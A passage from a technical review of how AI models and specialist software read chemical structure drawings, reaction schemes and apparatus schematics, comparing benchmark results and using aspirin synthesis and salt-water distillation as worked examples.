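3. It checks the three-dimensional arrangement wherever the reference fixes one, for example to tell L-alanine from D-alanine.
4. At metal atoms and some others, it roughly checks the angles between the attached groups.

A flexible molecule may fold in any way that passes these checks, because the drawing doesn't specify its overall shape.

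The 300 drawings include 70 natural products, which are complicated molecules from living things, and 171 structures from research papers, of which 156 contain a metal. The other 59 cover different arrangements of groups around a central atom. The last column of the table adds the answers that failed only at step 3 or 4 to the successes, and so gives the share with the right atoms and connections:

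| Model | All drawings | Natural products | Research papers | Right atoms and connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.0% | 85.7% | 69.0% | 93% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 71.3% | 82.9% | 62.0% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7% | 80.0% | 45.6% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 84.3% | 37.4% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54.0% | 65.7% | 45.6% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.7% | 64.3% | 29.2% | 59% |
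| GPT-6 Sol | 45.7% | 55.7% | 34.5% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.7% | 51.4% | 33.9% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.0% | 34.3% | 12.9% | 36% |

On average, the nine models succeeded on 67.1% of natural products and 41.1% of structures from research papers. Average success also fell with size, from 65% for molecules with up to 51 atoms to 38% for those with 108 or more, although the larger molecules tended to be of different kinds. The nine models all succeeded on the same drawing in only 29 cases.

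GPT-6 Astra got the atoms and connections wrong in 22 of the 300 cases. Most of its 72 failures were errors in the three-dimensional arrangement or the groups around a metal. GPT-6 Luna usually failed at a much earlier check, giving the wrong number of atoms in 136 cases. The prompt may have caused some of these errors, since it specified "all explicit hydrogens" when the checker also required the implied ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this wording was ambiguous.

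The price varied more than the accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 8 cents per drawing, or roughly $77,000 for a million drawings, and GPT-6 Astra cost 56 cents, or roughly $563,000 for a million. Claude Opus 5 cost $2.54 per drawing and did worse than both. Plain transcription into SMILES should be cheaper, because the model wouldn't have to build anything.

### Why the two sets of scores do not fit on one scale

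GPT-5's 20% on MolRecBench-Wild and GPT-6 Astra's 76% on MolDraft are not directly comparable, because the two tests measure different things. For MolRecBench-Wild, Yang and colleagues wanted a single transcription of each image, while a MolDraft agent could enlarge the drawing, run code and correct itself. The MolDraft team also cleaned up many of its images by removing compound numbers and coloured highlights and replacing symbols that only the caption explained. MolRecBench-Wild deliberately includes this kind of clutter.

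In other ways MolDraft is harder. Two thirds of its molecules contain a metal, and an agent that reads the drawing perfectly can still fail to build the molecule. No system was evaluated on both tests, and none of the nine models tested on MolDraft is a specialist recogniser, so it is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra reads a journal figure better than MolScribe does. Anyone with access to both models could test this, since the MolRecBench-Wild images and scoring code are public.

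A large improvement since GPT-5 is still the most likely explanation. A model that misread four out of five drawings could hardly produce the right atoms and connections for 93% of MolDraft's molecules, even with good tools.

### What code and self-checking add

Code lets a model work on a drawing piece by piece. The model can crop and enlarge a crowded corner, note the pixel position of each atom, and use a chemistry library to count hydrogens. MolDraft can't show how much this helps, because every model had command-line access in every run.

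In the closest comparison, a second run, GPT-6.1 Sol had only the image viewer and the command line. It solved 67.0% of the drawings, compared with 71.3% with all four tools. It solved 33 drawings only with the full set of tools and 20 only with the smaller set. If the extra tools made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the benefit is plausible but not certain.

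Xu and colleagues also read the logs of individual sessions, in which self-checking seemed to work well for mistakes in building. Qwen3.8-Max checked a picture of its half-finished metal complex and found that it had added the same oxygen twice. It later found a ring that had folded back onto the metal, fixed both mistakes and passed. Claude Opus 5.5 measured distances in another complex, found that one ring had ended up far from its metal atom, and rebuilt that part by hand. It was the only model to solve that drawing.

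Misreadings are harder to catch this way. Claude Fable 5.1 mistook a hatched wedge for a solid one in a drawing of a marine natural product. It then checked the structure it had produced against its own notes on the drawing, which contained the same mistake, and concluded that they matched. This kind of check can detect a misreading only if the model reads the image afresh.

Tools can also hide a model's failure to read part of a drawing. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a script to build malayamycin A, a natural product, from a drawing that specifies the spatial arrangement at six carbon atoms. The script recorded the wedges at four of them but missed the two thick lines that showed the arrangement at the others. The model generated all four possible versions, calculated their energies and kept the lowest. But the energies were very close, and a molecule's energy can't be used to tell which version a chemist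 drew. The result had one carbon the wrong way round. GPT-6 Astra interpreted the thick lines as bonds coming towards the viewer and got all six right.

Looking at the image more often doesn't always help either. Claude Opus 5 used all 100 of its calls on one cobalt compound, including 46 views of the image, and never wrote a structure.

### Reading or remembering

A model that has seen thousands of drawings of aspirin may recognise the next one as a whole, without following its bonds. Both methods give the same answer for well-known molecules, but the model has to follow the bonds to identify a new or slightly altered molecule correctly.

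MolDraft doesn't cleanly separate reading a drawing from remembering the molecule. Its images have no names attached, but the natural products are all published compounds that a model may know. In one session, GPT-6.1 Sol typed the exact SMILES string of a famous plant compound and then built the mirror image from the drawing. The string may well have come from memory. The checker found no answers that copied the reference coordinates in 2,700 attempts. This rules out memorised coordinates, but a model could still have recognised the molecule.

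A simple control is to take the image away. Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *ChemExplain*, did this with multiple-choice questions based on published papers. Each question shows a molecule or reaction, states an observed effect and offers four explanations, each of which points to a different feature of the drawing. A question of this type could show aspirin, state that it breaks down in damp air, and offer the ester link, the acid group, the ring and the methyl group as possible reasons. On 600 of the questions, the team removed only the image and left the text as it was:

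| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.0% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5% | 24.5% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The scores without the image may be slightly below that because unreadable answers counted as wrong, as did cases where a model gave three different answers to the same question in three tries. The models got almost nothing from the text alone.

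This control can't distinguish recognition from careful reading, however, because a model that recognises aspirin at a glance also needs the image. A stricter control would change a single bond in the drawing of a familiar molecule and check whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind with faulty handwritten characters, and the models often did badly.

A model can also answer the questions in *ChemExplain* without transcribing the full structure, because the four options already name the features to look for. This probably explains why few of the strongest model's errors came from misreading. GPT-5.4 got 140 of the 600 questions wrong, and a chemist who reviewed its reasoning attributed only ten of those errors to misread structures. In 100 cases, it had identified the right features but chose the wrong one as the main cause. ChemVLM, an older model tuned for chemistry,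 misread the structure 100 times.

To test this diagnosis, Chen and colleagues added written descriptions of the relevant features, after two chemists had checked the descriptions. GPT-5.4 then answered eight of the ten misread questions correctly, compared with two when it tried again without them. The sample is small, but the result supports the idea that these errors came from misreading the image rather than from gaps in chemical knowledge.

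The benchmark's own team got weaker results when it used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to find the passages in a paper that discuss a particular structure. Without the compound's printed label, only half of the passages the model found were about the right compound, because papers often contain many molecules that differ in a single group. With the label, 76% were. The team also tried converting the structures into SMILES first, with MolScribe and DECIMER, but kept the images because only 154 of 489 passed its quality checks.

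### Images compared with written descriptions

Another way to measure reading is to do it for the model. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ChemArgus*, collected competition-level chemistry problems and wrote a description of what a competent reader would take from each figure. Seven models attempted the same problems with the images and with the descriptions. If a model does better with the descriptions, it probably loses something when it has to read the figure itself. These are the scores for solving a whole problem in one go:

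| Model | Images | Descriptions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 61.5% | +7.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.5% | 34.5% | +7.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 29.3% | 36.0% | +6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.2% | 29.8% | +6.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.8% | 33.4% | −0.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 27.3% | 26.2% | −1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.5% | 46.5% | −2.0 |

Four models scored about seven points lower when they read the figures themselves, and the other three scored no lower. Guo and colleagues attribute the split to differences in the models' visual ability. That is plausible for Gemini, which scored high in both columns, but less convincing for MiniMax M3, whose low scores in both suggest that it couldn't do much with the figures' content in either form.

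The pattern did not hold for Claude Opus 5 when the models solved a problem one part at a time and were given the correct result of the previous part. In that setting, it scored 3.2 points higher with images than with descriptions. Judging by the problem types, the results also seem to cover more than structure drawings, so the seven points are only a rough estimate of how much a model loses when it reads a molecule from an image instead of a description.

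The team also tested having a separate model, Qwen3-VL, turn the images into text on request. Claude Opus 5 scored 46.2% with these descriptions, down from 61.5% with human-written ones and also below its score when it viewed the images itself. An intermediary that reads images less well than the main model can evidently lower the main model's score. But GLM-5.2, which had only text to work with, rose from 23.5% with the human descriptions to 52.0% with Qwen3-VL's. It is hard to see why machine-written descriptions should help so much more than careful human ones, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

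### What targeted training adds

General models improve with each generation, but training aimed at structure drawings can still improve them a great deal. The vision-language model from Wang, Pan and colleagues, published in July 2026, adds two modules to Qwen3-VL, between the vision encoder and the language model.

The first module teaches the vision tokens about bonds. For the training drawings, software works out which square of the image each atom falls in and marks the pairs of squares whose atoms share a bond. The module learns to predict these pairs. From each token i it computes two short vectors, $h_i^{\text{src}}$ and $h_i^{\text{dst}}$, and estimates the probability of a bond between tokens i and j as

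$$\hat{A}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{h_i^{\text{src}} \cdot h_j^{\text{dst}} + h_j^{\text{src}} \cdot h_i^{\text{dst}}}{2\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where d is the length of the short vectors and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The sum has the same value in both directions. Each token then takes in information mainly from the tokens to which it probably has a bond. In aspirin, the token with the acid group's carbon would draw on the ring corner next to it and largely ignore the acetyl group nearby.

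The second module brings in an SVG version of the drawing, a text file that lists its letters and lines with their positions. Such a file already contains much of what a recogniser has to find out, so this could look like an unfair advantage. The results without the second module suggest that it matters little:

| System | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL with ordinary fine-tuning | 50% |
| The same, with MolSight's additional training data | 65% |
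| MolSight without the SVG module | 79% |
| MolSight, 8 billion parameters | 81% |
| MolSight, 32 billion parameters | 83% |

The extra data accounts for 15 points of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning, and the new design for about 16 more. Wang, Pan and colleagues cite an earlier paper's scores of 78% for DECIMER and 66% for MolScribe. A general model with suitable training can therefore match specialist recognisers on drawings of this kind.

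The 8-billion-parameter model's remaining errors are probably small. About one answer in five was wrong, but the average Tanimoto similarity between its answers and the correct molecules was 0.998. A wrong atom usually lowers the similarity much more than these figures imply, so most of the errors are probably in the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms, which many molecular fingerprints ignore.

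All of these scores are for drawings of molecules from PubChem. These drawings lack the clutter of the journal figures on which Guan and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored at most 60%.

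## How reaction schemes are turned into ordered steps

To recover the chemistry from a reaction scheme, a program must correctly identify every molecule and work out which substances turn into which, in what order and under what conditions. Software now does this second task fairly well when the reactions are drawn on one line, but clearly worse when they are drawn in a loop.

### What a scheme adds to its molecules

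The textbook synthesis of aspirin starts with salicylic acid. In the scheme, an arrow points from salicylic acid on the left, numbered 1, to aspirin on the right, numbered 2. The label above the arrow is "Ac2O, H+". Ac2O is acetic anhydride, which supplies the acetyl group, and H+ stands for an acid that speeds up the reaction. Schemes in research papers often add the solvent and other conditions.

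Salicylic acid is the reactant, aspirin is the product, and the acid is a catalyst, which the reaction doesn't use up. Acetic anhydride is also a reactant because part of it ends up in the aspirin, although its position above the arrow suggests a condition. *RxnCaption* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives reactants above the arrow as an example of what software can hardly resolve from the layout alone. The scheme also leaves out the by-product, acetic acid. The complete reaction in SMILES is `O=C(O)c1ccccc1O.CC(=O)OC(C)=O>>CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O.CC(=O)O`.

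Longer schemes vary more in layout. A teaching laboratory can first make the salicylic acid from methyl salicylate (oil of wintergreen), which adds a second arrow to the scheme. If the two steps don't fit side by side, the scheme wraps onto the next line. It branches if salicylic acid has one arrow to aspirin and another to a different product. It becomes a cycle if an arrow leads from aspirin back to salicylic acid, to show that aspirin breaks down in damp air.

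Compound numbers link the drawings to the text and to other figures. They usually rise in the order of the steps, but a scheme can run from 5 to 4 to 3.

### From a picture to a list of steps

Suppose a figure shows the two-step route from oil of wintergreen to aspirin. Most programs go through roughly these stages, though some convert the molecules earlier:

1. **Find the parts.** A detector draws a box around each molecule, arrow and piece of text. This figure has three molecules, two arrows and some text at each arrow.
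2. **Assign roles.** The program groups the boxes into reactions. Methyl salicylate is the reactant of one and salicylic acid its product. Salicylic acid is also the reactant of the other, and aspirin is the product. The text at each arrow becomes that reaction's conditions.
3. **Order the steps.** Salicylic acid is the product of one reaction and the reactant of the other, which fixes their order. In a cycle this rule finds no first step.
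4. **Convert the drawings.** A specialist recogniser turns each boxed molecule into SMILES, and the program replaces compound numbers with the structures they stand for.

The result is two lines, `COC(=O)c1ccccc1O>>O=C(O)c1ccccc1O` and `O=C(O)c1ccccc1O.CC(=O)OC(C)=O>>CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`, each with its conditions.

Some programs skip the third stage. RxnScribe, a neural network from 2023, lists the molecules and conditions of each reaction. Xu, Bai and colleagues point out in *ReactBench* (2026) that its output doesn't give the order of the steps or the shape of the whole scheme. Ordinary code can often rebuild the order from shared molecules, but only if the program has read a shared molecule such as salicylic acid the same way in both reactions, or knows that both reactions refer to the same box.

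### Finding the parts and assigning roles

RxnScribe takes in the whole image and writes out a sequence of box coordinates and roles. Its developers also labelled 1,378 real schemes, and later teams still use the 138 in its test set. Under the strict rule, a reaction counts only if every reactant, condition and product is present in the right role. Each predicted box must also overlap the reference box sufficiently:

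$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)} \geq 0.5$$

This is the same ratio as Tanimoto similarity, applied to areas. A softer rule ignores text and accepts a reagent in the role of reactant. If acetic anhydride is drawn above the arrow and the program labels it a reactant where the reference labels it a condition, the answer fails the strict rule but passes the softer one. Testers then calculate the F1 score over reactions instead of documents. Neither rule checks any SMILES, so a program could get a perfect score by working out which drawing belongs where, without identifying a single molecule.

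In *Towards Large-scale Chemical Reaction Image Parsing via a Multimodal Large Language Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on RxnScribe with more training data. They generated 60,200 synthetic schemes from a reaction database and trained their model, RxnIM, on most of these, then on RxnScribe's real schemes. RxnIM also reads the text at the arrow and sorts it into agents, solvents, temperatures, times and yields. Its headline soft F1 of 88% is the average of 91.2% on synthetic schemes and 84.8% on real ones.

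MACReD, from 2026, divides the work. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MACReD*, use separate modules to find molecules, arrows and text, then score every possible link between two items i and j:

$$s_{ij} = \alpha_1 s_{ij}^{\text{space}} + \alpha_2 s_{ij}^{\text{chem}} + \alpha_3 s_{ij}^{\text{init}}$$

The first term reflects the positions on the page. The second is higher if the two molecules have similar fingerprints and matching charges, as salicylic acid and aspirin do. The third comes from a general multimodal model's initial prediction of the reactions. The weights α add up to 1. The program drops links with low scores before it assembles the reactions.

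These are the strict F1 scores on RxnScribe's test set, with RxnScribe's and RxnIM's taken from the RxnIM paper:

| Layout | RxnScribe | RxnIM | MACReD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 84.1 | 86.0 | 83.3 |
| Several lines | 74.7 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Branch or tree | 63.0 | 71.4 | 77.0 |
| Cycle or graph | 52.7 | 60.7 | 57.7 |
| All | 69.1 | 72.1 | 75.2 |

MACReD's lead comes from branching schemes. It scores slightly below RxnIM on single lines and cycles, but the three-point gap on cycles isn't meaningful because they make up only about 7% of the test schemes, or roughly ten images. The drop in scores from single lines to cycles is more credible because all three programs show it.

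Removing MACReD's arrow module lowers its overall score from 75.2 to 35.4, about as much as removing molecule recognition, which lowers it to 33.4. Arrows matter most on graph-like schemes, where the score falls from 57.7 to 8.2 without the arrow module and to 28.3 without molecule recognition. A reader can guess that a reaction drawn in a single line runs from left to right, but has no such default for a cycle.

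Song and colleagues built a harder test of 400 schemes, split equally among four layouts. Under a slightly different rule for text, RxnScribe's strict score fell to 34.9 and RxnIM's to 37.4. Their own model, RxnCaption-VL, scored 59.8 and also did worst on cyclic schemes. Training on 60,200 synthetic schemes evidently prepared RxnIM poorly for the variety in real papers. Models trained on synthetic drawings of single molecules have much the same problem.

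RxnCaption-VL's main idea is to have the language model identify molecules by number instead of by coordinates. A separate detector draws a numbered box around each molecule, and the model then uses the numbers to describe the reaction, for example that molecule 1 turns into molecule 2. General models did much better this way. On the harder test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's soft F1 was 6.0 with coordinates and 66.6 with box numbers.

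That result also indicates that much of the failure behind some very low published scores was in the format of the answer. Tang and colleagues report that several open general models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 0 on RxnScribe's test set, and conclude that the task is beyond small models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got a soft F1 of 43.8 on the same test set once Song and colleagues numbered the molecules.

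With numbering in place, finding the molecules is nearly solved. Song and colleagues' detector finds 98% of them, and perfect bounding boxes would raise RxnCaption-VL's strict score by only four points. Most of the remaining errors come from deciding what belongs to which reaction.

### Following branches and cycles

ReactBench tests this directly. Xu, Bai and colleagues asked 24 general multimodal models 1,618 questions about more than 1,300 schemes from journals and patents. The best scores were:

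| Task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Read a yield, condition or label at a given place | 90% |
| Trace a path, for example to the next compound | 92% |
| Find or count starting points, end points and steps | 64% |
| Identify the overall shape, such as a tree or a cycle | 65% |

The models date from 2024 to the first half of 2026. Newer ones may do better, but improvement over older models has been uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traced paths correctly in 90% of cases but identified the overall shape in only 47%, slightly less than Claude Sonnet 3.5. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL identified the overall shape in 43% of cases when it reasoned at length before answering, compared with 57% when it did not.

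In a scheme whose arrows ran from compound 5 to 4 to 3, models ignored the arrows and predicted the next compound from the usual numerical order. A model that does this would put the steps in the wrong order even if it read every molecule correctly.

When Qwen2.5-VL-72B received error-free information about the scheme, its score for finding start and end points rose from 46% to 63%, so misreading accounted for a good part of its errors. Xu, Bai and colleagues conclude that the main problem is reasoning, since models still made many mistakes with this information, but their evidence does not fully support that conclusion.

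For extraction, the 92% matters more than the 65%, because a program can trace one arrow at a time and ordinary code can then assemble the steps without determining whether the figure is a tree. Errors about end points are more serious because they can make an intermediate look like the final product.

### Getting the molecules right as well

*ChemVA* (Rao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds structure recognition, using a model trained to recognise common groups of atoms as units. In aspirin, it would look for the benzene ring and the acid group, then mark where each attaches to the rest of the molecule. On 100 reaction problems from graduate entrance exams, ChemVA recognised 92% of the structures, compared with 86% for RxnScribe's recogniser, 68% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% for GPT-5.

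Once it has a compound's SMILES, ChemVA looks up the name in PubChem and includes it in the prompt for a language model. Llama 4 scored 49% on the whole set of questions with SMILES alone and 61% with names. Language models evidently make better use of a name such as "aspirin" than of the SMILES for the same compound. The method can't help with a compound that has no PubChem entry.

Published figures are often denser than exam problems. A substrate scope shows one general reaction with variable groups, followed by a grid of its products. A screening table lists the same reaction under different conditions. In either case, the program has to combine a general drawing with footnotes and the details of each entry. In a scope based on salicylic acid, for example, the general drawing might have an R on the ring, and the grid would show only the aspirin derivatives. The program would have to work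 backwards from each product to the salicylic acid it came from.

RxnMiner can do this. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RXNMINER*, gave a general model written instructions from chemists and a set of tools. MolParser reads the drawn molecules, the model decides which entry each belongs to, and a program compares a product with the general drawing to find R and fills it in on the reactant's side. Their test has 603 figures with 8,547 reactions. For a reaction to match, all reactants and products must be exactly right, including their three-dimensional arrangement. The agent in the middle column could run several steps but lacked the instructions and chemistry tools:

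| Model | Alone | As a plain agent | With RxnMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 21.0 | 59.6 | 71.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.0 | 54.6 | 64.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 34.0 | 26.5 | 47.0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 31.0 | 15.5 | 41.0 |

For three of the five models, most of the improvement came simply from working as an agent. RxnScribe scored 2 on this test. Stronger models do better without help. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 alone and 86 with RxnMiner, but another Claude model judged those results instead of the fixed scoring program.

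ChemEAGLE, an earlier system that its developers have since revised, follows a similar principle. In *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2025), who also built RxnIM, number the molecules in the figure and let the language model refer to them, while other software supplies the structures. Structures copied from a tool were correct in 91–98% of cases, compared with 70–82% for those the model wrote itself. On 424 figures, ChemEAGLE scored an F1 of 82.2% for exactly correct reactions and cost up to 60 cents per figure.

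However, ChemEAGLE scored only 25 on Hu and colleagues' test. Hu and colleagues may have run an earlier version, and the scoring rules differ. The two teams also disagree about the right answers. When Hu and colleagues relabelled 170 pages from ChemEAGLE's benchmark, their labels agreed with the originals for 74% of the molecules. Neither team's ranking of the other's system is therefore very useful. The comparisons of one model with and without tools are more reliable, and both teams found large gains from adding tools.

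Better structure recognition alone would leave most of the reactions in *RxnExBench* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) wrong or incomplete. The study tested nine models on 266 scopes and screening tables, and about three quarters of the errors involved a wrong structure. When the models were given the correct SMILES for every drawn molecule, the best F1, from GPT-5.5, rose from 23.2% to 42.7%. When the catalyst, solvent, temperature, time and other conditions also had to be right, the best score with correct structures was 15.9%. The models had no tools, so these results are weak evidence of how an agent such as RxnMiner would perform.

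### How errors compound

If a scheme contains n structures and a program reads structure i correctly with probability p_i, the probability that it reads them all correctly is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

The complete aspirin reaction has four substances: salicylic acid, acetic anhydride, aspirin and acetic acid. Guan and colleagues' balanced model correctly read about 76% of drawings from US patents and 49% of those from journals. At those rates, it would get all four right in 0.76⁴ ≈ 33% of patent schemes and 0.49⁴ ≈ 6% of journal schemes. To get all four right nine times in ten, it would need to read each structure with about 97% accuracy.

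The formula assumes that errors are independent, so one misreading makes another neither more nor less likely. Without that assumption, if 76% of structures are read correctly, the share of schemes that are fully correct could be anywhere from 4%, if the errors are spread across as many schemes as possible, to 76%, if they always occur together.

Real errors probably tend to occur together. The structures in a scheme usually share a drawing style and scan quality, and a reactant and its product share most of their atoms. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 5 missed the same chlorine atom in a reactant and its product, which made all three reactions in a table wrong. The true share of fully correct schemes is therefore likely to be higher than 33% and 6%, but when a scheme is wrong, several of its molecules may be wrong in the same way.

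Programs can use chemical context to correct some errors. MACReD uses the fact that reactions neither create nor destroy atoms as a loose guide. If a recogniser reads an O in aspirin as S, the program can flag the error because nothing to the left of the arrow or above it contains sulphur. The check has to be loose because schemes often omit by-products, so it misses other mistakes. If the recogniser adds a methyl group to the aspirin, the starting materials still contain enough carbon and hydrogen to account for it. The missing chlorine would also pass, because it was absent on both sides.

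The text of a paper can also help correct errors. In one article, ChemEAGLE attached a group at the wrong position on a ring, but the compound names in the text gave the right one. Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier to estimate how likely each extracted reaction was to be correct. When people checked only the 35% of reactions with the lowest scores, the accuracy of the whole set rose to 96.6%. Misread structures were harder to catch than other errors because they usually look like valid molecules.

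Extraction errors can matter less in a training corpus than in a single route that a chemist wants to follow. Chen and colleagues used ChemEAGLE to extract 60,103 reactions from photochemistry papers without human review, then trained smaller models on them. When they deliberately added misread structures to the data, the effect depended on what the model was meant to learn. A model that ranked reaction conditions did no worse, but one that predicted products scored 24 percentage points lower.

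### What schemes leave out

A chemist reading the aspirin scheme learns to combine salicylic acid with acetic anhydride and an acid. The scheme omits the amounts, the order in which to add them, how to tell when the reaction has finished, how to separate and purify the aspirin, how to check its purity, and which ingredients are corrosive. A school worksheet has these details in words. Research papers give them in the experimental section or a supplementary file, and patents give them in their worked examples.

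Some schemes give temperatures, times and ingredient proportions, and screening tables often have a footnote with the details shared by all entries. Figures very rarely cover purification or safety.

Chen and colleagues measured part of what the figures lack by running ChemEAGLE on 19 articles, for which a curated database had indexed 2,149 reactions. ChemEAGLE recovered 55.5% of the reactions from the figures alone and 70.9% from the figures and text together. About 12% of the reactions appeared only in the text. In other cases, the figure referred to a compound from an earlier scheme, or the text gave the conditions. The test covers only which reactions a paper reports, so it probably understates how much someone trying to carry them out from the figures alone would miss.

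Screening tables in figures also list failed experiments, which databases rarely keep. In the photochemistry data, 21% of the conditions gave no product. A model trained on the full tables ranked the best conditions first in 49.7% of new tables, compared with 10.8% for a random order. A model trained only on the best conditions from each table did far worse than the one trained on full tables.

### How much a scheme gives away

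One view is that a scheme contains the most valuable part of a synthesis. Choosing a series of reactions that leads to the target can take a chemist much longer than carrying out any one of them, and a published scheme shows a series that worked. A trained chemist can often fill in the missing details from similar reactions. The photochemistry results suggest that software can fill in some of them too, at least for a type of reaction with plenty of data.

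The opposite view is that a scheme is of little use without the written procedure and practical skill. Two people with the same aspirin scheme can get very different results if only one of them knows how to crystallise a product. Software is also still unreliable at combining all the relevant parts of a paper. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a survey, describes this as a major obstacle to turning papers into working protocols automatically. It cites the RxnBench benchmark, on which no model correctly answered more than half of the questions about whole papers. Newer models may have passed that mark, but answering questions about a paper correctly does not guarantee a successful experiment.

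Both views are right about different readers. A scheme can save an experienced chemist a lot of planning, while a beginner would mostly be unable to act on it. Written procedures help both groups, so they are the higher priority for developers to filter. Schemes come next, particularly where the text doesn't describe the same route. None of the benchmarks measures how much a scheme helps someone in a laboratory. A study could measure this safely by giving students the scheme for a harmless compound, with or without the written procedure, and comparing the yield and purity of their products.

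## How apparatus schematics encode an equipment setup

Reaction schemes rarely show what equipment the chemist uses, which is often shown in an apparatus schematic instead. Software can store a setup as a graph, much as it stores a molecule, with the pieces of equipment as nodes and the pipes, joints and signal lines between them as links. Programs can already extract such graphs from industrial diagrams with moderate accuracy. Drawings of laboratory glassware have no standard notation, and existing benchmarks don't measure how well AI models can transcribe them.

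### Distilling salt water as a list of connections

A school textbook might illustrate distillation with a burner heating a flask of salt water. Steam leaves through a side arm near the top of the flask, where a thermometer measures its temperature, and enters a condenser, a glass tube inside a wider one. Cold tap water runs through the outer tube, so the steam in the inner tube turns back into water and drips into a beaker. The salt stays in the flask.

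The drawing has seven parts: burner, flask, thermometer, condenser, beaker, tap and sink. They have six connections:

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Burner | Flask | Heat |
| Flask | Thermometer | Temperature reading |
| Flask | Condenser, inner tube | Steam |
| Condenser, inner tube | Beaker | Distilled water |
| Tap | Condenser, outer tube, lower end | Cooling water |
| Condenser, outer tube, upper end | Sink | Cooling water |

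The list has to distinguish the condenser's two tubes. If it listed only "condenser", a program following the connections from the tap could wrongly trace tap water to the beaker.

Glassware sketches often have no arrows, so the reader also has to infer which way the liquid flows. For example, the condenser's downward slope indicates that water runs into the beaker and not back into the flask.

The list records that the thermometer belongs to the flask, but not where its bulb sits. The drawing shows the bulb next to the side arm, where it measures the temperature of the steam and not of the salt water, which is slightly hotter.

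Neither the drawing nor the list gives the volume of the flask or the length of the condenser. They don't specify that the flask must be heat-resistant glass or that rubber tubing is good enough for the cooling water. They also omit the operating conditions: how strongly to heat the flask, how far to open the tap and when to stop. A student also needs some skill to fit the joints so that no steam escapes, and to heat the flask gently enough that salt water doesn't splash into the condenser.

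### Glassware sketches and industrial diagrams

Glassware sketches follow loose conventions. Illustrators may draw a flask as a simple outline or shade it to look like glass, and many leave out the clamps and stands. They may label the parts with words, with letters explained in the caption, or not at all.

Engineers document industrial plants in piping and instrumentation diagrams (P&IDs), which use standard symbols. The international standard ISO 10628 defines symbols for equipment such as vessels, pumps and valves. ISA-5.1, from the International Society of Automation, defines symbols for instruments, which it shows as circles with letters inside. The first letter gives the quantity measured and the later ones give the instrument's function, so the thermometer in the salt-water set-up would be a circle labelled TI, for temperature indicator.

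Real diagrams are less uniform than the standards suggest. *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (Zhu, Duong and colleagues, 2026) describes older diagrams that companies produced over decades under different drafting standards. *Case Study* (2025), a paper on digitising plant documents, says that handwritten notes and differences in style can make symbols harder for software to recognise.

DEXPI is a data format for exchanging P&IDs between design programs. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (Alimin and Schweidtmann, 2026) describes a P&ID as containing connections and specifications, such as the material and rating of each piece of equipment. A DEXPI file for the salt-water set-up could therefore record the type of glass and the size of the flask, but the student couldn't learn from it how to fit the joints.

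DEXPI files are awkward for language models because the format was designed for engineering software. In earlier work by Alimin and Schweidtmann's group, one simple page took more than 150,000 tokens. Alimin and Schweidtmann converted the files into a more readable graph, which reduced token use by 85%. They report that models answered questions 18% more accurately from graphs than from images of the diagrams.

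### How software digitises an industrial diagram

Many industrial diagrams exist only on paper or as images. Stürmer, Graumann and Koch (2024), in *Transforming Engineering Diagrams*, describe the usual way to convert them, in which separate programs handle separate tasks. If an engineer had drawn the salt-water set-up with standard symbols, the software would work roughly like this:

1. A neural network trained on labelled symbols draws a box around each piece of equipment and assigns it to a class, such as vessel or instrument.
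2. A text-recognition program finds the labels. Some systems read them and attach each one to the nearest symbol. The version that Stürmer and colleagues built only uses them to keep the next step from mistaking letters for pipes.
3. Another program traces the lines. It looks for horizontal and vertical ones first, then slanted ones, and joins rows of short dashes into dashed lines.
4. The last program assembles the graph. It attaches each end of a line to the nearest symbol or to another line, and adds a junction where three or more ends meet.

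A small error can change the result as much as it does in a structure drawing. If the line from the flask to the condenser has a gap, the graph may have no path for the steam. If two unconnected pipes cross on the page and the software adds a junction, the graph shows the cooling water mixing with the distilled water.

The drawings' size also makes them hard to process. *SynthPID* (Prasad and Mahapatra, 2026) gives a typical size of 7,000 by 4,500 pixels, with some symbols only eight pixels across. Software therefore cuts the page into overlapping tiles and processes each one separately. Where a tile's edge cuts through a pipe, the program adds a temporary node so that it can rejoin the two halves later.

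Stürmer and colleagues compared this approach with Relationformer, a neural network that finds the symbols and predicts the connections together. It considers the detected objects in pairs, much as MolScribe does with atoms when it predicts bonds. Prasad and Mahapatra later trained the same kind of network on synthetic diagrams. They report these scores for connections:

| Method | Training diagrams | Score |
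|---|---|---|
| Separate programs | 60 real | 45.9% |
| Relationformer | 60 real and 500 synthetic | 75.5% |
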